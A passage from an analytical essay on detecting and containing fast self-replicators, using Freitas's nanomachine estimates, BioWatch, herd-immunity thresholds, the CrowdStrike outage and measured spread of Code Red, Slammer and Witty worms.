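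The time of first detection also depends partly on luck. Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, treat the time from the start of spread to first detection as a random variable that depends on mass screening and on whether people with symptoms see a doctor. In the simplest version, every infected person has the same small chance of being detected each day. The middle 90% of outbreaks are then detected at sizes spanning nearly six doublings, the same spread that luck produces among surviving lines from single founders. A threshold set at 95% certainty allows for most of this bad luck, unlike one based on the average.

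Fast growth makes some replicators easier to detect. Freitas considered seabed machines that live on the carbon compounds there, and assumed that monitors would detect the heat they released. A machine that copies itself ten times as fast releases ten times as much heat per second, so monitors can detect the population at a tenth of the size. Faster copying still leaves less time to respond. With an e-folding time of 1,000 seconds, Freitas's monitors would detect the machines before they had used a billionth of the available carbon, about six hours before they could use it all if nothing else slowed them. With an e-folding time of 100 seconds, monitors would detect a population a tenth as large, but less than 40 minutes would remain.

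Growth rates also vary from place to place. Land holds 99.98% of the mass of living things, and the rate at which plants take up carbon varies about fifteenfold across it. Freitas expected such differences to make replication speed vary widely. If monitors find 1,000 replicators that double every three hours in poor surroundings, but miss one that doubles every hour somewhere richer, a projection from the known group alone will show the population reaching a million in 30 hours. The missed group will catch up with the known one after 15 hours, and the total will reach a million after about 20.

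Harm may also begin before detection. If damage is proportional to numbers, it doubles with each doubling time of delay, even when the response comes well within the window. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) points out that health authorities that wait for a set number of cases will always be too late to prevent some infections, because early growth is exponential. If the loss becomes permanent at a population smaller than the detection threshold, the logarithm is negative and there is no window.

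### Quiet growth followed by harm

Freitas thought the hardest case would be a replicator designed to destroy living things rather than feed on them. It would multiply as inconspicuously as possible until it reached some critical population, then stop copying itself and start doing damage. He called this pattern "Build/Destroy".

The response window has two parts. The formula gives the first, which is the time the population takes to grow from the detection threshold to its critical size. The second is the time the population then needs to do irreversible damage, and it does not depend on the doubling time. If people can recognise the replicator only by the harm it does, they lose the first part.

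One of Freitas's calculations shows how short the second part could be. He estimated that about 42 grams of hypothetical microscopic machines could fatally damage a human body in one second. One milligram would need about 60 years, because dividing the number of machines by some factor multiplies the time by the square of that factor. But if the machines doubled every 69 seconds, the fastest rate Freitas considered plausible, one milligram would become 42 grams in 18 minutes. A milligram found early is therefore almost harmless if somebody stops it from replicating.

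Freitas argued that defenders of equal technical ability would have three advantages during the quiet phase. They could stockpile many defensive machines in advance. These machines could concentrate on attacking, while their opponents also had to copy themselves and hide. Disabling a complex machine also generally takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destructive phase began, only the advance preparation would remain fully effective. All three advantages depend on detection, so a replicator that hid well enough could cancel the second and third.

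### False alarms

A monitor can find smaller populations if it reacts to weaker signals, but it will then usually react to more harmless ones as well. How many of its alarms are real depends on how common releases are. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* gives the standard formula, which amounts to

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

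Here *p* is the probability of a release in a given period, *s* is the probability that the monitor detects it, and *f* is the probability of an alarm when there has been no release.

Suppose a release happens on one day in ten years, and a monitor detects 99% of releases. If it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, about 73% of its alarms are real, and people could reasonably act on one immediately. Suppose engineers then make it ten times as sensitive, and as a result it gives a false alarm on one day in 100. Over ten years it produces about 37 false alarms and one real one, so only 2.6% of its alarms are real.

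A second, independent test with the same error rates would bring the figure back to 73%, but it takes time. If a replicator doubles every hour, the more sensitive monitor detects it 3.3 hours earlier. If the second test takes five hours, people have 1.7 hours less to respond than with the less sensitive monitor. The same calculation applies to intruder alarms in company networks.

BioWatch, an American system that has monitored city air for biological weapons since 2003, shows how long confirmation can take. According to *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, collecting a sample takes up to 24 hours, fetching it up to four and testing it up to eight. A result therefore arrives 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures a germ. Even with perfect sensitivity, a system this slow would leave at most two of the 14 hours in Freitas's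 dust example.

BioWatch's tests also produced 149 mistaken detections from 2003 through 2014, about one a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Health authorities disregarded the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Most of the false alarms came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularaemia (rabbit fever). Repeating a test that confuses two species does not help much, because the second result is likely to be wrong for the same reason.

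The Department of Homeland Security tried to shorten the delay with sensors that would trigger a field test immediately. It dropped that plan in 2018 because of the cost and frequent false alarms. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals like those of a dangerous germ. The department then planned to cut detection time to between four and nine hours, using software that would learn what normal air looks like. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department later paused this programme too. FEMA (2026), the US emergency agency, was still offering $35 million in grants for the original BioWatch in July 2026.

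More monitors produce more false alarms. If each of 600 collectors gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, at least one would do so on 45% of days. A simulation study of disease monitoring, *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, found no method reliable enough for a large system, because each either missed most outbreaks or gave too many false alarms.

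One way to reduce false alarms is to wait and see whether the signal continues. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* illustrates a rule that raises an alarm only after several consecutive days above a threshold. With each extra day of waiting, a replicator that doubles every three days goes through a third of a doubling, while one that doubles every hour goes through 24 doublings.

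Waiting for stronger evidence need not add much delay if monitors take readings often enough. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) calculated the shortest delay any detection method can achieve when false alarms must be rare. For a signal that jumps to a new level and stays there, cutting false alarms from one in a thousand readings to one in a million doubles the delay. For a signal that grows exponentially against constant random noise, their formula implies that the same improvement adds only about half the signal's doubling time, because the signal soon rises well above the noise. These results hold in the limit of very rare false alarms and assume that monitors know how the noise behaves. They don't cover errors like BioWatch's, where the monitor correctly detects something but misidentifies it.

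People can also take limited precautions before they are sure. Under the planned replacement for BioWatch, a positive field test would have been enough to redirect a building's ventilation or keep people out, but handing out medicines would have required laboratory results. Faster detection helps little if the later steps remain slow. In 2015 GAO warned that it was uncertain how many lives a faster BioWatch could save, partly because that depended on how quickly others responded.

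### Watching the whole biosphere

Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by geostationary satellites to find fast-growing hot spots. Over the longer term, he also wanted direct sampling on land, at sea and in the air. Finney objected that gray goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone had built a global system of microscopic monitors. Bradbury replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots, and that infrared space telescopes could be pointed at the Earth. Infrared monitoring would help against replicators that run hot, but much less against ones that stay cool or grow slowly.

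Freitas calculated what it would take to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. He allowed 100 seconds for each of the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ cells. The job would require 10²¹ microscopic monitors with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres. They would use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1% of the power that people generate. If one milligram of hostile machines infested a large redwood tree, a monitor would find the first of them in about a tenth of a second.

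That discovery is fast because about 100 million machines are already there. A single machine that did not multiply could escape notice for months. If it multiplied with an e-folding time of 100 seconds, and each copy sat in a different cell, monitors would typically find the first one when there were about 300,000. Without limits from heat or distance, the machines could convert the biosphere in another hour and three-quarters. Even this enormous monitoring system would add much less time than the heat limit, which by Freitas's figures stretches the process to months.

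The monitors would also need to be very accurate. They would inspect about 10¹⁹ cells per second, so even one error in 10¹⁵ inspections would raise 10,000 false alarms every second. Keeping false alarms to about one a day would require no more than one error in 10²⁴ inspections. Three independent inspections, each wrong once in 100 million, could achieve this. But the two extra inspections would take 200 seconds, during which Freitas's fastest plausible replicator would double almost three times.

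## How a response can overtake a growing population

Finding a replicator early helps only if people can then remove copies faster than it makes them. If each copy produces new ones at a rate *r* and the response removes each copy at a rate *m*, the population changes at

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *m*)*N*

so it shrinks whenever *m* is greater than *r*, whatever its size. Against a replicator that doubles every hour, the response needs a removal rate that would by itself more than halve the population every hour. Keeping up such a rate gets harder with time, because the work grows with the population. After ten doublings, the same rate means about a thousand times as many removals per hour.

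### How large a population a fixed defence can hold

A fixed defence can make only so many removals per hour. Suppose it has *M* machines and each takes a time *t*_destroy to find and disable one replicator. Together they remove *M*/*t*_destroy replicators per unit of time, while *N* replicators add *N*/*τ*. Here *τ* is the e-folding time, which is 1.44 doubling times. The two rates are equal when

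*N* = *Mτ*/*t*_destroy

Freitas gives this ratio in terms of mass, so he implicitly assumes that a defender weighs the same as a replicator. He expects *t*_destroy usually to be much shorter than *τ*. If *t*_destroy is one second and *τ* is 100 seconds, one kilogram of defenders can hold 100 kilograms of replicators constant.

The balance is unstable. If the population is half the size the defence can hold steady, the defenders eliminate it in one doubling time. At 90% of that size, they need 3.3 doubling times. If the population is 10% above that size, the excess grows to 20%, 40% and then 80% over successive doubling times, and the defenders never catch up.

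For a replicator that doubles every hour and defenders that take a minute over each one, the ratio gives these limits:

| Defenders | Largest population they can hold | Time one founder takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87,000 | 16.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 173,000 | 17.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 866,000 | 19.7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 87 million | 26.4 hours |

Doubling the number of defenders or halving the time each removal takes gives the response one more doubling time. Halving the replicator's growth rate gives it much more. A thousand defenders could then contain 173,000 replicators, and a single founder would need almost 35 hours to reach that number.

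Freitas's scheme for clearing airborne dust machines with nets shows that a small defence can have enough mass but still be too slow. The defenders and their nets would weigh 88 million kilograms in total, with 88 kilograms launched from each of a million sites. That is about 1/4,000 of the mass of dust needed to darken the sky. But a single sweep would take 24 hours, and dust that was still growing exponentially would double about 45 times in that period.

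Freitas expected the defenders to catch up once shading had ended the exponential growth. But by his figures, the dust could still add 31 times its sky-darkening mass during a single sweep, slightly more than the 28 times the nets could hold. As the nets thinned the dust, light would also return, and the remaining dust could grow faster again. He suggested a faster sweep of about 15 minutes, which would outpace even exponential growth but need 10,000 times as much netting, or about 44 million tonnes.

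### Rare targets and survivors

The ratio treats *t*_destroy as constant, but it includes the time spent searching, and searching takes longer when there are fewer targets to find. Let *s* be the average time one defender would need to find a lone replicator, and *k* the time it needs to disable one after finding it. With *N* replicators present, each removal takes *s*/*N* + *k*, and the largest population the defence can hold becomes

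*N* = (*Mτ* − *s*)/*k*

To eliminate a population, a defence must be able to find the last replicator faster than that replicator copies itself. With *k* at one minute, the thousand defenders in the table can hold about 37,000 replicators instead of 87,000 if one defender working alone would need five weeks to find a single replicator. If it would need ten weeks, the calculated number is negative, so the thousand cannot hold even a small population. Together they would take about 100 minutes to find a lone replicator, which makes a new copy every 87 minutes on average.

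Removing nearly all of a population also gains less time than might be expected. If a response destroys 99.9% of the replicators that double every hour and then stops, the population recovers in ten hours. One survivor out of a billion could restore the whole population in 30 hours. Defenders therefore have to keep searching after the visible replicators are gone.

### Testing the defenders' advantages

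These formulas make it possible to test the three advantages that Freitas gave to defenders: preparation, efficiency and leverage.

Preparation increases *M*, but the time gained grows only with the logarithm of *M*. Ten years of steady production instead of one adds 3.3 doubling times. If people spread the stock evenly over 100 regions and cannot move it quickly, a replicator that appears in one region faces 1% of the defenders, which shortens the available time by 6.6 doubling times. Having machines already in place may help more by saving the time needed to make and deliver them. Against the replicator that doubles every hour, responding 12 hours sooner has the same effect as a stock 4,096 times larger.

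*τ* reflects the defenders' advantage in efficiency, because it doubles if a hostile replicator devotes half of its effort to hiding and defending itself. But good hiding also increases *s*. When the last few replicators are hard to find, the outcome depends on whether *Mτ* is larger than *s*, so a replicator benefits from hiding that halves its copying speed but triples the search time.

Freitas illustrated leverage with a small bomb that destroys a large bomb factory. He also argued that disabling a replicator should take far less energy than replication, so a defence would add little heat to the environment. But the defenders are complex machines too, and an attacker could design replicators that break them. If one defender were lost in every hundred encounters, a stock of a thousand would remove about 100,000 replicators before running out.

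### Sending one replicator after another

Unlike a fixed stock, a counter-replicator can grow along with its target. But if it starts a time *h* after its target and has the same doubling time *T*, its population stays smaller by a factor of 2^(*h*/*T*). It can catch up by starting from many copies, copying itself faster or feeding on its target.

Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, simulated the equal-speed case for computer worms on a network with 300,000 vulnerable machines. When the harmful worm had infected a certain share of them, a counter-worm started from one machine and protected every uninfected machine it reached. In the most favourable of the delayed releases, when only 0.01% of machines were infected, the counter-worm saved less than 3% of the vulnerable machines in the median of 100 runs. Releases at 0.1% or later had a negligible effect. Weaver and Ellis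 expected the counter-worm to save only half of the machines even if both worms started at the same moment.

At 0.01% infection, the harmful worm had 30 machines, so by the share formula a single competitor should get 1/31 of the total, or 3.2%, on average. Luck in the first few copies lowers the median to about 2.3%. The harmful worm doubled about every 50 seconds at first, so it reached 30 machines in roughly four minutes. Starting the counter-worm from 30 machines would have produced an even split, and starting it from 270 would have saved about 90% of the machines. Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers can use any such improvement too.

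The outcome changes if the counter-worm can also take over infected machines. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) calls such a program a predator: it removes the harmful worm from infected machines and protects clean ones in advance. In the simplest case, both programs contact other machines at the same rate and every contact by the predator succeeds. If *u* is the share of machines that neither program has reached, *x* the infected share and *y* the predator's share, then

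d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*u* − *y*)

d*y*/d*t* = *ry*(*u* + *x*)

Since *u* + *x* is everything the predator does not yet hold, it spreads as though the harmful worm were not there. Infections peak when *y* equals *u* and then fall towards zero. If the harmful worm had *L* times as many machines when the predator started, and both were still rare, the infected share at the peak is

(√(*L* + 1) − 1) / (√(*L* + 1) + 1)

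| Harmful worm's head start, in doublings | Final infected share if the counter-worm can enter only clean machines | Peak infected share if it can also take over infected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94% |

A predator released late eventually wins, but the worm may have infected most machines by then. This may be acceptable if the worm only uses their processing power, but the predator is little help if the worm immediately erases their files.

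In *WORM vs. WORM*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed turning a captured worm into a counter-worm that disinfects machines the original has infected. They simulated this with three real worms, Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and reported that it worked with several ways of spreading, though with important limitations. Weaver and Ellis were more pessimistic, largely because they doubted that a latecomer could get into infected machines. Attackers usually close the weakness they came through, as Hajime did, or otherwise stop competitors from using it. A counter-worm that cannot get into infected machines can only compete as a rival for uninfected ones, so the middle column of the table applies to it.

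### Welchia and Blaster

A real attempt began in August 2003 with a worm called Welchia. The Blaster worm had started spreading among Windows computers on 11 August, and Welchia followed a week later, after Blaster's first surge had passed. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch for the weakness both worms used, and restarted the computer. It is doubtful that its author meant well. Weaver and Ellis note that Welchia also left a back door, and they think it patched machines to keep competitors out.

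Welchia caused more trouble than Blaster on several networks. Blaster searched for new machines at a low rate, but Welchia's faulty search method flooded local networks with traffic. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia nearly stopped web services on 50,000 computers of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Email and some shared drives also slowed. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the worm also entered Air Canada's network.

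The Navy had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm, but the worm that was supposed to remove Blaster disrupted its network. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) describes the disruption as the network's first serious shutdown, but a Navy spokeswoman told IT World Canada that earlier statements about the network being taken offline were inaccurate and that the worm had affected only its unclassified part. The worm arrived on a Monday afternoon, and staff had contained it by Wednesday morning.

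Part of the damage came from a design error that a more careful author could have avoided. The harder problem is that nobody can test a counter-replicator on every system it might enter, and its author can't control where it goes. Weaver and Ellis add that restarting an important computer may do more harm than leaving a fairly harmless worm on it.

*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* suggests that companies and government agencies might use active defences on dedicated networks they own, where the legal objections are weaker. Weaver and Ellis reply that patch management is a better option for these owners, because a central server can use software already installed on each machine to send a correction to all of them at once. The server does not have to search for the machines, and the correction cannot spread to machines that belong to anyone else.

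### Shields against nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed "active shields", systems of defensive nanomachines that would recognise and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells fight infection. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, objected in a 2000 essay for *Wired* that such a shield could itself get out of control and attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Later that year he called a shield "outlandishly dangerous", in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote.

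Freitas and Merkle answered that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences. They favour banning the most dangerous replicators while monitoring and regulating safer kinds of nanotechnology. They also quote a later remark by Joy, from 2003, that people should do whatever they can to "give the good guys a head start". These arguments support developing defences but don't settle whether a shield might malfunction.

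Freitas prefers defenders that do not replicate, which is a better answer to Joy. If a fixed stock of defenders malfunctions, the damage is limited to what the existing machines can do, whereas a malfunctioning counter-replicator could copy itself and spread the fault. But a stock large enough to guard the biosphere could still do a great deal of damage. Freitas's scheme would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell about once a year, so monitors that mistook a harmless species for a threat could destroy it within a year. People would have some months to notice and switch the monitors off, if the monitors still responded to commands.

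In 2006, Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote a NanoShield proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund for the programme, but said it would not pay for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. ("Utility fog" is a hypothetical swarm of tiny linked robots.) The money was to go instead to a study by Freitas, for which the foundation listed a budget of $30,000 over two years.

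The study was to examine whether heat makes dangerous replicators impossible. Freitas had preliminary evidence that assembling diamond atom by atom might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures to sustain a microscopic replicator that threatened the world. A desktop factory could avoid this problem by refrigerating the small space where the first steps happen. If he was right, assembly errors alone would keep such a replicator's growth rate below zero in the open, and nobody would have to release a shield against it.

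### Vaccines that spread

Biology offers a counter-replicator with a built-in limit. Researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that would pass from one animal to another, because catching and injecting enough of them is impractical. If each vaccinated animal passes the vaccine to *v* others on average, and those pass it on in turn, one injection eventually protects

1 + *v* + *v*² + … = 1/(1 − *v*)

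animals, as long as *v* is below 1 and most animals are still unprotected. At a value of 0.5 one injection does the work of two, and at 0.75 it does the work of four. The chain of transmission dies out by itself, so people keep control of how far the vaccine goes by choosing how many animals to inject.

The limit holds only while the vaccine keeps its original properties. The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine spreads from vaccinated children to some of their contacts, which gives extra protection. In places with low immunity, it has occasionally evolved back into a form that causes paralysis and started new outbreaks. A self-spreading vaccine could likewise become more transmissible or more harmful, and the more it has to spread to be effective, the more opportunities it has to evolve.

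### Taking away what it needs

Vaccination works by denying a replicator hosts, so it belongs to a family of responses that never touch the replicator itself. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of hosts that one infected host goes on to infect when every other host is susceptible. If a fraction *p* is immune, each infected host infects only *R*₀(1 − *p*) others. Infections decline when this number is below 1, which requires

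*p* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

The threshold is 50% for an *R*₀ of 2, 67% for 3, 80% for 5 and 93% for 15. If a vaccine protects only 90% of those who receive it, an *R*₀ of 3 requires vaccinating 74% of the population instead of 67%.

This formula does not include doubling time, so an infection that passes to three new hosts within an hour has the same threshold as one that takes a month. Advance immunity is therefore especially valuable against fast replicators, because once it is in place, nobody has to detect anything or make a decision.

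Immunity below the threshold still slows an outbreak. If infected hosts infect others and recover at constant rates, an infection with an *R*₀ of 3 behaves as follows:

| Immune in advance | New infections per infected host | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | Original |
| 33% | 2 | 2 times as long |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 times as long |
| 60% | 1.2 | 10 times as long |
| 67% | 1 | No sustained growth |

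With half the hosts immune, the infection still grows, but people have four times as long to respond. The calculation assumes that hosts mix evenly. If 67% of a country is immune but only 40% of one isolated town is, each infected person there still infects 1.8 others, so the town can have its own outbreak.

Isolation reduces *R*₀ by shortening the time an infected host has to infect others. In the network that Weaver and Ellis simulated, an infected machine would at first reach a new victim about every 72 seconds. If it stayed connected for a day, its *R*₀ would be about 1,200, and people would have to protect all but about 250 of the 300,000 machines in advance to prevent an epidemic. If an automatic system disconnected every infected machine after five minutes, *R*₀ would be 4.2, and people would have to protect 76% of the machines. If it disconnected them after one minute, *R*₀ would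 be 0.84, and the worm would die out even if no machine were protected. *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, simulates how two methods of quarantining worms work together.

Agencies in 2003 were far from such coverage. Microsoft's patch had been available for about a month when Welchia arrived. According to Nextgov, the Department of Veterans Affairs had ordered staff to install the patch as early as 16 July, but so many machines still lacked it that the worm overloaded the department's network. Even the tax authority, which used automated tools, had not finished patching its machines.

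For a replicator that spreads over a surface, the equivalent of immunity is a strip with nothing to consume, like the firebreaks that bulldozers dig around forest fires. Suppose a burning area is a circle of radius *a*, its edge advances at speed *c*, and crews together clear a break at speed *b*. The smallest ring they can close before the fire reaches it has a radius of

*a* / (1 − 2π*c*/*b*)

To close a ring around a spreading fire, crews must clear ground more than 2π, or about 6.3, times as fast as the fire advances. If they work at twice that minimum speed, they lose four times the area that was burning when they started. For example, if a fire has a radius of 1 km and advances 100 metres per hour, crews clearing about 1.3 km per hour close a ring of radius 2 km after ten hours. If they start when the fire's radius is half as large, they lose a quarter as much area.

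A break fails if the replicator can cross it, as sparks cross a firebreak on the wind. Freitas thought the greatest near-term danger from nanomachines might come from simple ones that feed on a single uniform, energy-rich material and travel with it. His main example was tyre rubber and road asphalt. He estimated that roads contain about 30 trillion kilograms of asphalt, and vehicles could carry the machines past any gap in the surface. He suggested that regular monitoring and decontamination might stop them. Using different materials on different roads would also help, because a machine specialised for one material would have less to feed on.

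### Acting automatically

The Navy had a patch that would have kept Welchia out, but was still testing it. Earlier patches had caused problems, so the Navy tested each one thoroughly before installing it widely. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network, told Route Fifty that this caution usually "rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you". He wished the Navy had installed the patch two days earlier.

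A system that acts without waiting for people removes this delay. It also removes the chance to catch a mistake, and a mistaken response can spread as fast as a correct one. The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024 is an example. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives new instructions for spotting attacks. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released the update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

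The update made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company relied on tests from March when it released the file. It withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, many of them restarting repeatedly. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations.

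A worm that started on one computer would have to double every 3.4 minutes to reach 8.5 million in 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's faulty update did not have to copy itself, because the software that received it was already installed. Repair was much slower, because a computer that keeps crashing often cannot download a correction, and staff had to fix many by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that the number of the company's Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update by the afternoon of 29 July. That was almost 11 days after the release, or about 200 times as long as the faulty file had been available.

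CrowdStrike distributed the update centrally, the approach Weaver and Ellis had recommended over counter-worms. Their argument still partly holds after the failure, because the update reached only CrowdStrike's customers and stopped spreading when the company withdrew it. A counter-worm with the same fault could have spread to other people's machines, with no way to recall it. But a mistake limited to one company's customers can still be very large when the same software runs on millions of machines.

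Whether a response should be automatic depends on how many alarms are real and how much a mistaken response costs. If a share *q* of alarms is real, acting on every alarm does more good than harm when

cost of a mistaken response / loss that a correct one prevents < *q*/(1 − *q*)

Responding to every alarm from the earlier monitor, whose alarms are real 73% of the time, is worthwhile on average if a mistaken response causes less than 2.7 times the loss that a correct one prevents. For the more sensitive monitor, whose alarms are real 2.6% of the time, a mistaken response must cause less than about 1/37 of that loss. Disconnecting a computer for an hour or pausing an AI training job might meet this standard, but erasing a disk or releasing a counter-replicator would not. Weaver and Ellis reported in 2006 that the best worm detectors gave slightly more than one false alarm a day. If one of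 these detectors controlled a counter-worm, it would release the worm by mistake almost every day.

Sending a response to a few machines first can limit the damage from a mistake. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and its engineers had noticed the problem before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. During an hour's wait for the result, a replicator that doubles every hour doubles once, which is often acceptable, but one that doubles every minute doubles 60 times, so people have to test the response before the replicator appears.

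## Computer worms: measured spread and measured response

Computer worms are the best-measured case of humans responding to a fast replicator. A worm that picks addresses at random sends some packets to addresses that no computer uses, where researchers can record them. A monitoring system at the University of California, San Diego, covered about 1/256 of all internet addresses, so it received about one in every 256 packets such a worm sent.

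### Why random scanning gives an S-shaped curve

Three worms of the early 2000s, Code Red, Slammer and Witty, chose their targets at random from about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible addresses. Suppose *N* computers have the weakness a worm uses, *I* of them are already infected, and each infected one sends *s* scans per second. A scan finds a vulnerable computer that is still clean with probability (*N* − *I*)/2³², so

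d*I*/d*t* = *sI*(*N* − *I*)/2³² = *rI*(1 − *I*/*N*), where *r* = *sN*/2³²

This is the logistic equation, with *N* as the resource ceiling. Growth slows near the end because most of the vulnerable computers that scans reach are already infected.

A random-scanning worm also grows faster when more computers are vulnerable, because more of its scans hit a target. It therefore fills a larger population sooner, whereas bacteria take slightly longer to fill a larger flask. If twice as many computers are vulnerable, the worm grows twice as fast and needs only one more doubling to infect them all. Slower spread in small populations gave users of uncommon software some protection.

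### Code Red, Slammer and Witty

Code Red attacked computers running Microsoft's web server software. In the version that appeared on 12 July 2001, every copy worked through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly scanned machines that older ones had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. A version that scanned addresses at random appeared on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 machines infected in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The worm then stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed.

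Their data fit a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, a doubling time of 26 minutes. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a rate of 1.8 per hour to another network's records, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Later papers often give the doubling time as 37 minutes, but that is the e-folding time (the time to grow by a factor of about 2.7) for a rate of 1.6 per hour.

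Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each copy at first infected seven machines a minute and that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. These figures do not quite agree, because seven infections a minute means doubling every six seconds. Their average of 4,000 scans per second and count of 75,000 machines give a doubling time of about ten seconds, although they thought the true number of machines was higher.

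Witty appeared on 19 March 2004 and attacked firewall and other security software. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that it infected at most 12,000 machines. They gave no doubling time, but the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second at the peak, which implies that infections initially doubled in a little over four minutes.

| Worm | Machines infected | Doubling time | Time to saturation | From 100 machines to half the total |
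|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 359,000 | 23 to 26 minutes | Nearly complete after 14 hours | About 5 hours |
| Slammer | At least 75,000 | 6 to 10 seconds | 90% within 10 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Witty | At most 12,000 | About 4 minutes | About 45 minutes | About half an hour |

The last column, calculated from the growth equation, shows how much time is left to save half of the vulnerable machines if monitors notice a worm when it has infected 100. Even Code Red's five hours were too short for patching. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June, more than three weeks before the outbreak, but by the end of July only about 32% of the infected machines had it. The share rose to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August.

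That second outbreak grew more slowly. Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 0.7 per hour and inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. The direct survey suggests that owners had fixed about a third. Moore and colleagues counted some 275,000 infected machines by the end of the day. Patching had slowed the worm, but the worm's growth rate gave a poor estimate of how many machines remained vulnerable.

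### Competing for bandwidth

Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could try to infect the machine. Slammer fitted into a single packet and needed no reply, so it could scan as fast as the infected computer's internet connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 scans per second.

Slammer's total scanning rate across the internet stopped rising after about three minutes, at 55 million scans per second. At the early average of 4,000 scans per second each, fewer than 14,000 copies could have produced this traffic. Most of the 75,000 copies were therefore adding little, because they shared congested connections. Vulnerable machines remained, but Slammer was short of the bandwidth to reach them. From then on, more copies did not increase the scanning rate, much as the heat limit would leave Freitas's nanomachines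 adding a fixed mass per second however many there were.

The limit came too late to save many machines. If all 55 million scans per second had arrived, each remaining vulnerable machine would have received one every 78 seconds on average.

Slammer carried no code to damage its victims, but its traffic cut many sites off the internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it also disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals. Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's packets, which was unusually easy because few important services used the same port. The blocking relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, since nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. If Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to work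 out what had happened.

### A list of targets as a head start

A worm is rare for most of an outbreak. In a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines, the first 10,000 infections take 73% of the time needed to infect half. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm released with a prepared list of targets could skip this phase. Starting with 10,000 machines instead of one gives the worm a head start of 13.3 doublings.

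A simulated worm that sent 100 scans per second infected nearly all 300,000 machines in just under an hour. A version that started with a list of 10,000 targets, and whose copies coordinated their scanning to avoid repeating each other's work, took about 15 minutes. According to the growth equation, the ordinary worm should need 52 minutes, and starting with 10,000 infected machines should save 22 minutes. Coordination accounts for the remaining saving of about 15 minutes.

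A list also reduces the value of sensitive monitoring. If monitors notice the simulated worm at 100 machines, people without the list to contend with have 19 minutes before it reaches half of the population. With the list, the worm passes 10,000 machines within seconds, and people have about eight minutes. Detecting the first copy would add only a few seconds. Staniford and colleagues estimated that a worm with a list of nearly every vulnerable machine could finish spreading in less than 30 seconds.

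The Witty worm seemed to be the first real example of a head start. The San Diego monitors recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy had practically no chance of finding so many so quickly, and concluded that the worm's author had used a target list or machines compromised in advance.

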